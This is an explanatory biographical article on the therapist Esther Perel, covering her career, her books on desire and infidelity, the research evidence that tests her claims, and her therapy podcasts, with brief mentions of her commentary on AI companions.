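# Esther Perel: career as a therapist, author, podcaster and commentator on AI

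## How did Esther Perel become a couples therapist in New York?

Esther Perel (born 13 August 1958) is a Belgian psychotherapist who practises in New York and works mainly with couples. She became widely known for two books, one on desire and one on infidelity, and for podcasts of real therapy sessions. People now ask her about AI because some users treat chatbots as friends or partners. According to the career timeline on her website, she gave a talk on "artificial intimacy" at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in 2023, and her podcast featured a man and his chatbot girlfriend in 2026.

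For roughly the first twenty years of her career, Perel worked with refugees, immigrants and couples of mixed religion or culture, and she published nothing on sex.

### A childhood among survivors

Perel was born in Leuven, Belgium, though some biographies say Antwerp. In a 2019 interview with Krista Tippett, *The Erotic Is an Antidote to Death*, she described Leuven as "where I was born, before we came to Antwerp". Her parents, Sala Ferlegier and Icek Perel, were Polish Jews, each the only member of their family to survive the Holocaust. They came out of neighbouring camps on the same day, met on the road and entered Belgium illegally in 1945. The family moved to Antwerp when Perel was five, according to Hadassah Magazine's *Therapist Esther Perel on Reframing Our Relationships*.

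In both towns the family lived above its clothing shop, among Flemish neighbours. The household spoke Yiddish, Polish, German, French and Dutch. A few times a year the family became strictly observant, with special dishes for Passover and a walk of an hour or more to synagogue, then went back to eating shrimp. Perel told Tippett that this switching did much to shape her "cross-cultural life". She writes in *Meet Esther*, an autobiographical note on her website, that she drew directly on her own and her family's experience when she began treating families who had moved between countries.

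Perel's parents told her about the camps from the start, in a flat tone. Her later conclusions about the survivors around her matter more to her work than anything else in her upbringing. She sorts them into people who "didn't die" and people who "came back to life". People in the first group stayed fearful and mistrustful, and could not enjoy themselves because enjoyment meant they had stopped watching for the next danger. People in the second group went back to taking risks and looking for pleasure. Perel includes her own parents in the second group, because in their Leuven years they took the trolley to Brussels every Saturday night to go dancing. But in *Love Is Not a Permanent State of Enthusiasm*, a 2018 interview in The New Yorker, she also recalled that nobody in the house could be sad for two minutes, since no child's trouble could compete with Auschwitz.

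Perel's broad sense of "eroticism" comes from this division, by way of a conversation with her husband, Jack Saul, a psychotherapist who has treated survivors of torture. She asked him how one can tell that a survivor has come back. They settled on the return of risk, play and pleasure. A person cannot be on guard and let go at the same time, so someone who plays again must have regained at least some sense of safety. Perel concluded that the survivors who came back to life had understood the erotic as "an antidote to death", and she began to use "eroticism" to mean a feeling of being alive, curious and imaginative. Sex can express this feeling, though a couple can also have sex for years and feel nothing. In a 2013 interview with the American magazine The Sun, she argued that modernity had narrowed the word, and that eros once meant anything a person uses "to beat back deadness". In this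 broader sense, people in a revolutionary movement can feel erotic.

Perel applies this idea through an exercise borrowed from a colleague, Gina Ogden. Each partner completes the sentences "I turn myself off when..." and "I turn myself on when...". She says people answer the first with late-night email or worry about the children, and the second with dancing, friends or time in nature. Few of the answers concern sex. If a client names dancing but has not danced for years, Perel sends them dancing before she addresses anything sexual. Saying "I turn myself off" instead of "you turn me off" also replaces a complaint about a partner with something the speaker can change.

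In a 2012 interview with the therapist Lori Schwanbeck, *Esther Perel on Mating in Captivity*, Perel said that there were two groups in Antwerp. Seven years later she told Tippett that this was "more a metaphor than a literal description", and that the frame had come to her only while she was writing her first book. The story is therefore an adult's interpretation of childhood memories and isn't based on a survey of survivors. It still works as a definition, because it makes clear what she means by the word, but it is weaker as evidence about couples. Even if trauma takes away the capacity for play, a bored couple has not necessarily lost the same thing, and Perel connects the two by analogy.

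### Two schools of therapy

After a trip across the United States in 1976, Perel studied educational psychology and French literature at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She earned one BA there according to Hadassah Magazine, or two bachelor's degrees according to The Sun. She also took part in street theatre and puppetry in Jerusalem. She then moved to Massachusetts for an MA in expressive art therapy, which uses the arts as treatment, at Lesley College (now Lesley University) in Cambridge. According to notes to an interview by the physician and podcaster Peter Attia, she next trained in family therapy at the Family Institute of Cambridge and then worked at the Massachusetts Mental Health Center, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School.

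Perel told Schwanbeck that her first training as a therapist was in psychodynamic therapy, a talking therapy concerned with unconscious motives and the effects of early relationships. She still draws on it with couples when she describes a small child who climbs down from a parent's lap to explore, then turns round to see how the parent reacts. If the parent looks pleased, the child goes further and learns that one can be both close to somebody and free. If the parent looks lonely or anxious, the child often comes back and learns to stay alert to a loved one's distress. Perel thinks the second child may grow into an adult who cannot forget a partner for long enough to enjoy sex. This explanation is psychodynamic because it traces a sexual difficulty to something the person learned in childhood.

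Family systems therapy treats a problem as a pattern between people rather than a fault in one of them. Families once usually came to it because a child was misbehaving, and the therapist asked what part the misbehaviour played in the family. Perel told The New Yorker that the child's behaviour was often a symptom of conflict between the parents, so therapists gradually began to work with the parents, and couples therapy grew out of that.

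Perel calls family systems theory her "real home". She took from it the principle that every living system has to balance stability against change. A family that changes all the time falls into chaos, and one that never changes goes stale. She also learned to see quarrels as loops, in which one partner's remark provokes a reply the other had not meant to make, which provokes something worse, and it is pointless to ask who began. She asks both what a quarrel repeats from the past, as a psychodynamic therapist would, and what keeps it going now, as a systems therapist would. She also trained in psychodrama, in which clients act out their conflicts, and in bioenergetics, which works through the body.

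### Mixed couples in New York

Perel meant to spend one year in New York and never used her return ticket. The date of the move is uncertain. Her own timeline lists it under the late 1980s and the 1990s, but according to Attia's notes, she had been in private practice in the city for more than 35 years. Those notes mention the card game she launched in 2021, which would place the start of her practice in the mid-1980s.

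In New York she studied with Salvador Minuchin, one of the founders of family therapy. In Minuchin's "structural" method, the therapist looks at who holds authority in a family and where the boundaries between its members run, and steps in during the session to shift them. The Sun dates this training to the late 1980s. According to a profile on the relationships website YourTango, Minuchin also supervised her clinical work.

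Over the same period she ran workshops for interfaith, interracial and intercultural couples at the 92nd Street Y, a Jewish community and cultural centre in Manhattan. The interfaith workshops ran for 18 years, according to Hadassah Magazine. She also taught couples and family therapy at New York University's medical school, where she was a clinical instructor for 13 years. Hadassah Magazine places the teaching in the 1980s and 1990s and calls her a professor, which overstates her rank. A YourTango profile written after her second book came out in 2017 still lists her on the faculty of the psychiatry department's Family Studies Unit, so it is unclear when her affiliation ended.

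The best record of how she worked in these years is a talk she gave at a conference on intermarriage in October 1989. The *Journal of Jewish Communal Service* published it in January 1990 as *Ethnocultural Factors in Marital Communication Among Intermarried Couples*. Perel (1990) argues that tradition persists even in a mixed marriage, which looks like "the victory of love over tradition". A couple may ignore religion for years and then, when marriage or a child comes up, become what one client calls "fierce representatives" of faiths they thought they had left.

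Her treatment had three steps. The therapist first uncovered the emotional conflict surrounding the religious one, then helped each partner work out what his or her background meant, and finally helped them negotiate over weddings, holidays and children. In her view, couples who started by negotiating got stuck.

In one of Perel's examples, Mike and Susan have agreed to keep a Jewish home and raise Jewish children, but Mike wants Susan to convert before the wedding. Susan says she will convert only when she feels ready, if at all, and they have called the wedding off. When asked what would happen if Susan made the same demand of Mike, both admit that the relationship would end. In a fairly pure form of family systems work, the discussion then moves from religion to the relationship itself. Only Mike has the power to break things off, Susan feels coerced, and Mike fears she will not keep her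 word. Perel writes that once they had dealt with these problems, they could settle the religious question.

The psychodynamic side is easier to see with Debbie and John. Debbie, whose background is close to Perel's own, is the only child of Holocaust survivors. After five years with John, who was raised Episcopalian, she still cannot introduce him to her parents, and she cannot tell her own feelings about marrying a non-Jew from theirs. Perel wants her to separate from her parents emotionally before she decides what being Jewish means to her. John, who has lost touch with his family's past, has the opposite task, and each can help the other.

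For the later steps, Perel used structured exercises in which the partners compared what their parents had taught them about their own group and the other's. The partners were to become "anthropologists of each other's cultures and archaeologists of their own history".

Two ideas in the article recur in nearly everything she has written since. One is that couples negotiate between autonomy and togetherness, and that a trait which attracted one partner to the other can later become a grievance. For example, a Jewish partner from a close family may like a Protestant partner's independence but experience it as distance in a bad month. She takes this point from earlier work by Joel Crohn. The other idea is that the two spouses are now at the centre of marriage, where the extended family and its culture used to be. The article does not connect these ideas to sex, as her later work does.

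The article does not show whether the treatment works. The couples are composites from her private practice, and she does not report how many couples she saw, how many stayed together, or how her method compares with others. This was common in clinical writing at the time, and a therapist could still learn a good deal from the cases.

Her years with mixed couples also shaped how she argues. She told Schwanbeck that whenever she hears a truth about family life in one place, she knows people somewhere else believe the opposite. A couple who come at nine o'clock may believe intimacy means telling each other everything, while the couple at ten may believe it depends on privacy. In 2000 she set out her approach for other therapists in "A Tourist's View of Marriage", a chapter in Peggy Papp's handbook *Couples on the Fault Line*.

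### Her professional standing

Perel's highest degree is the master's from Lesley. YourTango's profile lists her as a licensed marriage and family therapist and a sex therapist certified by AASECT, the American professional association for sex educators, counsellors and therapists. A speaker's page for a continuing-education programme, *Esther Perel, MA, LMFT*, lists the same licence and no doctorate. YourTango also calls her a psychologist, and she has described her early work as that of a "cross-cultural psychologist", but the law behind her licence, the New York State Education Department's *Article 163*, covers marriage and family therapy and three other fields, not psychology.

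An applicant for this licence today needs a graduate degree in marriage and family therapy, or one in an allied field with equivalent coursework, and must also complete 1,500 supervised hours with clients and pass an examination. Perel's art therapy degree would presumably count as one in an allied field, though the rules may have been different when she applied. According to the New York State Education Department's *FAQs Education Requirements*, New York has restricted the practice of marriage and family therapy to people with a licence, a permit or an exemption only since 1 January 2006, so her first two decades of work came before the requirement.

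The licence shows that she is qualified to treat couples, but it does not make her a researcher, and she does not claim to be one. She told Schwanbeck that she has no set model and that her work leans more towards art than science. Her authority rests on about four decades of listening to couples in several languages. That experience is a good source of ideas about what goes wrong between two people, but a poor guide to how common a problem is or what causes it, because she sees only people who have chosen to seek help and outsiders cannot check her cases. She also has no technical background in computing.

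The scandal over President Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which became public in 1998, turned Perel's attention to sex. She wondered why Americans could forgive a third or fourth divorce but were so unbending about infidelity, when more traditional societies had long tolerated it to keep the family together, though wives usually suffered for it. She had asked similar questions about mixed couples for years, and she started to write an article about this one.

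## What do her two books argue, and do the arguments hold?

Perel's article *Erotic Intelligence* appeared in 2003 in Psychotherapy Networker, a magazine for therapists. It opens with a conference session about a couple who had enjoyed light sadomasochism until their second child was born. The wife then wanted more conventional sex, and the husband didn't. The therapists in the audience spent two hours discussing what might be wrong with a man who wanted to tie up his wife and a woman who had liked it, and nobody mentioned pleasure. Perel suggested that the wife, with a baby constantly at her breast, may already have felt confined enough.

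Perel argues that American therapists had brought the virtues of good citizenship, such as fairness, compromise and plain speech, into the bedroom, where they can produce "very boring sex". She says desire often feeds on power play, role reversal and unfair advantage, but adds that everything she proposes depends on clear consent. She also claims that Europeans feel less conflict between equality and sexual difference, citing a Spanish executive in New York who enjoys colleagues' compliments on her looks.

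One patient and some conversations with foreign colleagues after the conference cannot establish a difference between continents. Perel later withdrew part of the claim. After a book tour of 20 countries, she told Schwanbeck that the "crisis of desire" was not peculiar to the United States and had appeared wherever people had begun to marry for love.

The phrase "erotic intelligence" began as her husband's joke, modelled on IQ and emotional intelligence. Perel admitted to Tippett that at first there was nothing "substantive and scientific" behind it. She later used it to mean the ability to keep curiosity, play and imagination alive in a lasting relationship. The Utne Reader, a digest of the alternative press, put the article on its cover, and a book contract followed, according to notes that Substack published with a 2026 interview. The book, *Mating in Captivity*, appeared in 2006.

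### Why a safe home can weaken desire

The argument starts from a change in marriage. Couples once married for economic support, children and social standing, and found much of their companionship among relatives, friends and neighbours. Contraception then separated sex from childbearing, and couples began to expect sex to come from desire instead of duty. People now want safety and excitement from the same partner. In Psychotherapy Networker's *Reinventing Couplehood* (2015), Perel called this "a tall order for a party of two".

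Perel argues that love and desire are hard to sustain together because they require different things, an idea she takes from the psychoanalyst Stephen Mitchell's book *Can Love Last?* People who love each other try to know each other and become closer, but desire requires some distance, since people want what they do not already have. Perel attributes this distance to "otherness", the fact that a partner is a separate person whom one can never fully know. Family life makes the distance harder to keep because children need routine and parents organise the home to prevent surprises. A couple can therefore lose desire through the same habits that make them good parents and reliable partners.

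Perel, again following Mitchell, thinks this familiarity is partly an illusion, so a new partner isn't the only cure. Two people agree, without saying so, to treat each other as safe and a little dull because that feels more secure. If a wife learns that the husband she thought dull is having an affair, she discovers that she did not know him as well as she thought. On this account, a couple don't have to invent any mystery, because each partner already has sides that the other has stopped noticing.

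Perel states the conflict in a milder and a stronger form. In passages of the book quoted by The Marginalian (2016), she says that love rests on both surrender and autonomy, and that the danger is fusion, in which two people merge so far that neither has a separate person to connect with. In the 2003 article, she writes that for many men and women intimacy itself "sabotages sexual desire". This stronger claim would make ordinary closeness a problem, rather than only an excess of it.

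Either version changes what a therapist should do. Perel says most couples therapists assumed that sexual trouble was a symptom of a troubled relationship and would clear up once the relationship was repaired. She treats sex and the relationship as parallel stories, because she kept meeting couples who loved each other and had no sex. To restore distance within the relationship, she encourages partners to keep some fantasies private, spend time apart, hint instead of always stating what they want, and watch each other from further away. When a client called Mitch complains that his wife has no sexual imagination, Perel asks what he does with his own.

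### Martha and Philip

A couple in the 2003 article illustrate this. Philip had desired Martha intensely, but his interest faded once she introduced him to her family and they accepted him. He turned to pornography and anonymous sex with people he met in bars, and Martha blamed herself. When Perel asked Philip for a sexual image that included his wife, he pictured the two of them kissing in the sunset and said he could no longer see her as a sexual object.

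Perel traces this to Philip's father, whose affairs had hurt the whole family. Philip's mother leaned on her son for support, and he responded by becoming moralistic and apparently sexless at home, while secretly finding it exciting to break rules. He came to equate sex with selfishness, so the more he cared for Martha, the less he could want her. Martha depended on his reactions to feel at all attractive, and her advances made him feel responsible for her.

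Perel proposed that they bring some of the transgression into their own relationship. She suggested that they email each other about their fantasies, memories and conflicts, since writing would put some distance between them. She also suggested that Martha let other men's attention matter to her. Martha began going to concerts and galleries with male friends, flirted a little, and found that Philip's every look mattered less. Philip was intrigued by what he called "her new voice". Martha told Perel that she now felt almost brazen when she initiated sex, and that knowing either of them could leave had freed them both.

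The case fits the theory, but Philip's history could also explain his difficulty. He had learned to separate sex from affection long before he met Martha, so his difficulty may be weak evidence about closeness in couples without such a history. Martha may have changed mainly because she gained confidence. Perel does not report how the couple fared later.

### The objection from attachment therapists

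Sue Johnson gave therapists nearly the opposite advice. She was the main developer of emotionally focused therapy, a treatment for couples based on attachment theory, which holds that adults, like children, need someone they can depend on to respond when they are distressed. Ferriss (2021) notes in *Iconic Therapist Dr. Sue Johnson* that the treatment has more than 30 years of peer-reviewed clinical research behind it. In Psychotherapy Networker's *Susan Johnson on the Power of Emotion in Couples Work*, Johnson argues that couples who have stopped having sex mostly lack emotional connection and security. She would first address whatever makes the relationship feel unsafe, and she expects the sex to improve as the partners open up.

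Other therapists had already taken Perel's side in this dispute. The Couples Institute's *More on The Great Attachment Debate* summarises a series of talks in which one speaker argued that desire comes from "differentiation", the ability to remain oneself while close to someone else. Johnson defended attachment theory a week later.

Perel accepts that people need security. Her image of the child who leaves a parent's lap to explore is close to attachment theory's picture of a secure child. She told Schwanbeck that she wants to cultivate secure attachment, but to several people, because a partner who has to meet every need for safety leaves no room for anything else. She also thinks that therapists' theories follow the worries of their society. Americans are often lonely, so their therapists write about connection, whereas people who live in close quarters with their extended families worry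 more about freedom. In a later interview with Psychotherapy Networker, about ten years after the book, she said that she sees couples who get along very well, love their family and haven't touched each other in six years, and that making them emotionally closer is often not enough.

Perel's cases suggest that she and Johnson are closer than this makes them sound. Mitch's wife, Laura, grew up with a mother who told her that sex was not for nice girls, and she wears turtlenecks in summer to hide her body. In therapy, Mitch learns that Laura's reluctance has nothing to do with him, and Laura learns that he uses sex to express feelings he cannot put into words and wants it only with her. He bursts into tears and says he is heartbroken, not angry. Perel asks Laura to hold him and leaves the room for a few minutes. Perel also works on Laura's fantasies, but the turning point comes when the couple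 start to feel safer with each other, and Johnson could have used the scene to illustrate her own method.

### What studies of couples have found

The most direct test of otherness is *In Search of Desire* (Prekatsounaki, Janssen and Enzlin, 2019), a survey of 662 heterosexual, premenopausal women in Flanders and the Netherlands, of whom 520 had a steady partner. The researchers measured "celebrated otherness" with 20 statements, such as "I keep seeing him with fresh eyes", which they had tried out on 116 students. They also measured intimacy, sexual desire for the partner, and how desirable and desired each woman felt.

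The table gives the results for women with steady partners. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The last column shows how strongly each factor predicted desire after the researchers accounted for the other two.

| Factor | Correlation with desire | Strength alongside the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Celebrated otherness | 0.46 | 0.06 |
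| Feeling desirable and desired | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Women who felt closer to their partners wanted them more, which counts against the stronger form of Perel's claim. Intimacy and otherness were also correlated at 0.67, so women who felt close to a partner tended to still find him intriguing. Longer relationships had less intimacy, otherness and desire. If desire faded because couples grew too close, longer relationships should have had more intimacy.

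The middle row gives Perel some support, since otherness was more strongly associated with desire than intimacy was. Its effect nearly vanishes in the last column, but the questionnaire on feeling desired included an item on whether the woman had "a vibrant sex life", which overlaps with the desire it was supposed to predict. Feeling desired also has a place in Perel's theory. Prekatsounaki and colleagues cite *Mating in Captivity* for the idea that desire requires seduction by a partner and some sense of being entitled to pleasure.

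The survey has other limits. The women volunteered online and answered only once, so nobody can tell whether otherness raises desire or desire makes a partner seem more interesting. Their average age was 31, and many had not been with their partners long enough to develop the problems Perel treats. The intimacy scale measured things like affection and time spent together, which differ from fusion. Prekatsounaki and colleagues also summarise a 2010 study by Sims and Meana, in which the women interviewed did blame overfamiliarity and desexualised roles for their loss of desire in marriage. Their accounts support Perel's description of how the loss feels, but they could be wrong about its cause.

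The psychologist Amy Muise and a colleague reviewed the wider research in *Does Too Much Closeness Dampen Desire?* They concluded that closeness generally goes with more desire and helps couples maintain it. To explain why many close couples still report little desire, they proposed, as an idea for future research, that closeness may support desire best when it comes with a sense of otherness. This keeps Perel's idea that desire needs otherness but drops the conflict with closeness, because couples would not have to become less close.

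There is less evidence that novelty, another of Perel's ingredients, protects desire from declining. In *Trajectories of Self-Expansion and Sexual Desire* (2025), Uppot followed 170 couples for 18 months, starting when they had been dating for 3 to 15 months. Uppot measured "self-expansion", the feeling that new and exciting experiences with a partner have broadened one's sense of self. People with more self-expansion reported more desire, and they reported more desire than usual when their self-expansion was higher than usual. But their desire still declined over time.

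These studies make it unlikely that closeness itself weakens desire in most couples. They fit better with the more modest claim that closeness isn't enough, and that people want a partner more when they can still see them as a separate person. To find out whether Perel's remedies help, researchers would have to assign couples to them and compare the results with another treatment, such as Johnson's.

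### Affairs in good marriages

Perel told Debbie Millman in PRINT's *Design Matters From the Archive* that readers of *Mating in Captivity* asked about its chapter on infidelity more than any other. She had written about desire inside the couple, and she wondered what happens "when desire goes looking elsewhere". She published *The State of Affairs* in 2017, after six years of concentrating on couples dealing with an affair.

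She begins with how hard it is to define an affair. In WHYY's *As marriage standards change, a therapist recommends 'rethinking infidelity'*, a 2017 radio interview, she said that people don't agree on a definition and that what counts as one keeps changing. Some people include pornography, or a dating profile kept active in secret. No church or other authority now decides this for everyone, so she wants couples to discuss early on what monogamy means to them.

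Perel thinks affairs were always painful but have now become traumatic, and she also uses her history of marriage to explain this change. When families arranged marriages for economic reasons, people often looked for love outside them. A spouse who was chosen as the other's only soulmate loses more when the other has an affair. Discovering it makes the betrayed partner feel replaceable and makes the couple's past look like a fraud.

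Perel accepts that an affair is sometimes a symptom of a bad marriage or a damaged person, as many therapists assume. But she also sees people who love their partners and were faithful for years before crossing a line they had drawn themselves. When she asks why, the word she hears most is "alive". In her account, a woman may have come to feel that she is only a mother, or a man that he is only a caregiver, and the affair brings back a part of the self that was lost. Such people want a different version of themselves more than a different partner. An old boyfriend or girlfriend from college can be so tempting because the affair lets them try out the life they didn't choose. Breaking a rule also gives them a feeling of freedom that they wouldn't get from the lover alone.

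*The State of Affairs* applies the theory of desire from *Mating in Captivity* to infidelity. On this account, the unfaithful partner leaves security for a while, hoping to return to it, and does not know how to take the same risk at home.

Perel's cases show that such affairs exist, but not how common they are. A person who has hurt a spouse also has good reason to prefer a story about lost vitality to one about selfishness. Perel estimates that about 80 percent of an audience would say, if asked, that infidelity had touched their lives, a figure that includes children, friends and lovers as well as spouses. When Psychotherapy Networker asked what made her views valid without numbers, she cited her life between cultures and the questions she raises.

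She also told WHYY that it has never been easier to cheat or harder to keep a secret. Most affairs would once have "died a natural death", she said, but partners now discover them mainly through phones, social media and computers. Devices plausibly leave a trail, but a therapist seldom meets couples whose affairs were never discovered, so she is badly placed to judge how many affairs stay hidden.

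### Is she too lenient towards the unfaithful?

A betrayed husband or wife could fairly object that Perel makes an affair sound like a journey of self-discovery. She refuses to treat an affair as automatically worse than other betrayals, and says that not having cheated gives nobody moral superiority, since the faithful partner may have been contemptuous, neglectful or sexually rejecting for nine years. But the comparison is flawed because neglect is usually visible, so the neglected partner can protest or leave, which a deceived partner can't do.

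Perel answers that understanding an affair is different from justifying it. She uses what she calls a dual perspective, which considers both what the affair did to one partner and what it meant to the other. Some couples come out of the crisis with a stronger relationship, and she sometimes tells them that their first marriage is over and they could begin a second one together. When asked whether she is recommending affairs, she compares an affair to cancer. People may grow through a serious illness, but she would not advise anyone to get one.

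Her treatment of a client in the 2003 article illustrates the distinction. Terry, a father of two, was infatuated with the family's young au pair and was thinking of sleeping with her. Without lecturing or encouraging him, Perel told him that the fantasy was "beautiful" and "pathetic", that it could not be compared with life at home, and that he probably never let his wife stir him in the same way. A few days later, over lunch, his wife talked about a former boyfriend. Terry would normally have been jealous, but this time he listened and found that he wanted her.

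The reply is less satisfactory on secrets. Perel sees partners both together and separately, keeps the separate conversations confidential, and does not require an unfaithful client to confess. The couple hear about this arrangement at the first session. She told Schwanbeck that revealing an affair can do more harm than keeping quiet, and that in some places a woman who admits to one runs serious risks. She also points out that therapists rarely demand a confession from someone who has faked sexual pleasure for 27 years. These are good reasons not to have a fixed rule, but a spouse may still spend months in therapy working on a marriage without knowing the most important fact about it, while the therapist does know.

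### Two talks and an anniversary edition

Perel's ideas reached most people through two TED talks. She gave the first, *The Secret to Desire in a Long-Term Relationship*, in 2013, in a small salon instead of on the main stage, and improvised it from memory. It has had more than 20 million views, according to her website. She gave the second, *Rethinking Infidelity*, in Vancouver in 2015, two years before her book on the subject. Monica Lewinsky spoke first that day and Perel last, which Perel called "very fitting", as Bell reports in *Unlocking Erotic Intelligence*. Together the talks have had more than 40 million views. In the same period, Perel advised the makers of the television drama *The Affair*.

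*Mating in Captivity* is available in more than 30 languages. The 2026 anniversary edition has a new preface, in which Perel explains how the book came about and discusses what has changed in 20 years, from dating apps to AI. She also recalls letters from readers who had no access to a therapist. The most common reaction, she writes, was that they hadn't known other people were going through the same thing. She wanted to find more ways to share what she learned in her office with the public.

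## How did her podcasts bring therapy to a mass audience?

Perel had recorded therapy sessions for about three decades before she made a podcast. She played the tapes to her supervisors and, later, to her students. When Jesse Baker, a producer at the audiobook company Audible, proposed a podcast, Perel had to ask what one was, according to Perel and Miller in *A Look Inside Couples Therapy*. Baker wanted each partner to tell a separate version of the relationship, as in *The Affair*, with Perel analysing the two. Perel was more interested in having both partners in the room, where the more one insists on a version of events, the more the other digs in. She told Baker that Audible could record real sessions in her office, as long as the couples were not her patients.

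### How an episode is made

To find couples for the first season of *Where Should We Begin?*, the producers advertised to people who subscribed to Perel's emails or had bought her online courses. More than 400 couples applied for ten places, according to Audible's *Esther Perel Unpacks Desire, Infidelity, And Partnerships In A New Podcast*. The first couples therefore already knew her work and probably liked it, which may have made them easier to help than sceptical couples. In Refinery29's *The Podcast That Listens In On Therapy Sessions With Real People* (2017), Perel said that more than 900 applied for the second season.

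Applicants fill in a questionnaire, as Perel's patients do, and the producers interview them by phone. The couples they choose have one three-hour session, the usual length of her consultations, and agree beforehand not to see her again. At the first recording, Baker and the sound designer, Paul Schneider, listened from the waiting area, crying and texting their partners.

The producers cut each session to about 45 minutes, so listeners hear roughly a quarter of it. They remove names and some identifying details. Perel adds commentary between parts of the session to explain what she is doing. In *We're on the Air*, LaGrotta and Aftab describe an episode in which a man is ashamed of his past. Perel tells listeners that she could spend a whole session on him alone, but that the couple came together and he needs to reach out to his partner. Without the commentary, a listener might not notice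 that she had chosen to focus on the couple.

### Saskia and Amin

The first episode, "I've Had Better", features a couple whom Perel calls Saskia and Amin. They have been married for 11 years and have three young children. A year before the session, Saskia discovered that Amin had been having an affair with a co-worker for a year.

In *Podcasting an Affair*, Perel explains that she looks for exactly where an affair hurt the betrayed partner, because this differs from person to person. Saskia came from a politically turbulent country where men attacked women and called them "meat". She had married Amin believing that he was the exception, so his affair also destroyed that belief. Amin said he had felt lonely and abandoned. Perel traced his behaviour further back, to a childhood in which he had learned to be compliant at home and rebellious outside. She had taken a similar approach with Philip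 in her 2003 article.

She also worked on how Saskia and Amin talked to each other. Broadly's *You Can Now Listen In on Other People's Couples Therapy* quotes her telling them that their communication "is terrible" and that they are competing over who destroyed the relationship first. She pressed Saskia harder than Amin, partly, she told Audible, because he was willing to listen and learn while Saskia was so defensive. The couple began to talk honestly about their sex life, but the session did not end in a reconciliation.

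A betrayed wife has good reason to be defensive, and the partner who had the affair can more easily seem cooperative. Open Path Collective's *Cloudy with a Chance of Esther Perel*, an otherwise warm review from a network of reduced-fee therapists, notes that Perel has acknowledged her view of infidelity is "a male-friendly one".

Perel applies her theory of otherness more directly in another early episode. A young Christian wife admits she enjoys sex only when her husband pretends to be Jean-Claude, a confident Frenchman. Perel blindfolds the couple, encourages the husband to speak as Jean-Claude, and ends the session by singing Edith Piaf. The exercise lets the wife experience her husband as a stranger instead of looking for one outside the marriage.

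### From Audible to Substack

Audible released the first episodes of *Where Should We Begin?* in May 2017. The series reached iTunes on 9 October, a day before *The State of Affairs* came out, and the public radio programme This American Life broadcast a 20-minute excerpt. In 2019 Perel moved to Gimlet, a podcast studio owned by Spotify. Podcast Business Journal (2019) reported that the show would appear first on Spotify from 10 October. Perel joined Vox Media's podcast network in March 2023, and by that July listeners had downloaded the show 50 million times, according to Lyon (2023).

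The podcast's format has become more varied over the years. On Apple Podcasts, *Where Should We Begin? with Esther Perel* also includes "Esther Calling" episodes, in which one person talks to her by phone for 45 to 60 minutes. In March 2026 the podcast featured a man with his AI companion, Astrid, and a live conversation about AI with the film director Spike Jonze.

Perel started *Entre Nous*, a newsletter and podcast on the publishing platform Substack, in October 2025. Free subscribers get monthly letters and the weekly episodes. For $9 a month, subscribers can also comment, listen without advertisements and hear bonus conversations, and those who pay $200 a year can ask her questions at live events. Thousands of people have paid subscriptions. Perel told Substack that she had always wanted to bring therapeutic ideas "into the public square" and now wanted a space of her own where readers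 and listeners could talk to each other.

### Colleagues as couples

In *How's Work?*, which Gimlet made for Spotify from November 2019, Perel holds one-time sessions with people who work together, such as co-founders or members of a family business. She wrote in *Letters from Esther #4* that people bring the habits they learn in relationships to the office. One of her techniques is to have business partners swap seats and speak from each other's point of view.

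The podcast is based on a claim about work that resembles Perel's account of marriage. People once worked mainly to earn a living and found meaning and belonging in religion and their community. Perel thinks they now expect work to provide meaning and belonging too. If she is right, a quarrel between founders can hurt as much as one between spouses, because each founder also depends on the other for a sense of who they are.

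The second season of *How's Work?* opened in April 2021 with a doctor and a woman who works for the government. According to Podcast Reports' *Second Season Premiere Of How's Work?* (2021), he wants to leave his job, and she secretly does a different job from her official one. The episode could almost have belonged to Perel's other podcast, since the two are a couple rather than colleagues.

Treating colleagues like a couple can obscure the fact that one may be able to fire the other. In an Apple Podcasts review of *How's Work? with Esther Perel*, a listener complained about an episode in which a man in charge presented himself as a victim while a woman who worked under him felt guilty. Perel learned from Minuchin to pay attention to authority, but a therapist who looks for each person's part in a pattern can still underestimate its importance.

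### The argument for therapy in public

Perel calls *Where Should We Begin?* "a public health campaign for relationships". She argues that few people can afford therapy and that couples rarely see how other couples behave in private. They compare themselves with couples in films and in photographs on social media, and assume their own troubles are unusual. Listening to strangers helps them find words for conversations they need to have at home.

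Therapists who support public therapy add that people otherwise usually see therapy in fiction. *Strictly therapy*, an article by the counsellor Sally Brown for the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, cites a review by the psychologist Otto Wahl of films released between 2000 and 2013. Seventy percent of the therapists in them touched their clients beyond a handshake. Wahl worries that such scenes teach people to accept behaviour they should question, and thinks real sessions are the best correction. The psychiatrists LaGrotta and Aftab also recommend the podcast for training psychiatry residents, who have to learn about couples therapy.

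These are good arguments for letting people hear how therapy works, but the public health claim is harder to support. Downloads measure how many people the podcast reaches, and Perel's evidence that it helps them comes mostly from what listeners tell her. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare couples who listen with similar couples who don't.

### Consent, performance and follow-up

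People at the podcast's New York launch questioned the ethics of recording live sessions. Perel responds that the couples are not her patients and that all of them signed waivers. In an interview quoted in Archer's *Can therapy help when it's not your own?*, she said she also asks the couples whether they accept that their story "will become a collective story".

The psychoanalyst Brett Kahr doubts that a client's signed consent is enough. He has turned down several television companies because he thought their producers had not considered the long-term effects on clients. Brown points out that nobody can fully consent to a broadcast without knowing how many people will hear it or how the press will react. Her example is "Gloria", a client whom a psychologist filmed with three famous therapists in the 1960s. Gloria understood that the film was for education, but cinemas across the United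 States showed it, and her daughter later wrote that it had harmed her mother for the rest of her life.

Perel's couples are better protected, because listeners never see them and the couples know from the start that the recording is for the public. Friends and relatives could still recognise a voice or an unusual story. Wahl replies that confidentiality belongs to the client, who may give it up as long as nobody coerces or persuades them to. Even by that standard the podcast is open to criticism, since a couple in crisis may accept publicity to get three hours with a therapist they could not otherwise see. Lyon, who admires Perel, finds "something dystopian" in hundreds of couples competing for her attention.

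Perel told Broadly that she refused television shows because, in front of a camera, a therapist no longer knows whether she is serving the couple or the audience. She thinks audio avoids this and gives the couple some dignity. But the couple and Perel both know about the microphone, and the Open Path reviewer found the couples "always high-functioning and game for the performance". The single session also pushes couples to reveal as much as possible, as soon as possible, according to a Vulture article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *How Esther Perel Turns Couples Therapy Sessions Into Podcasts* (2020). That makes for good listening, though some couples may need to go more slowly.

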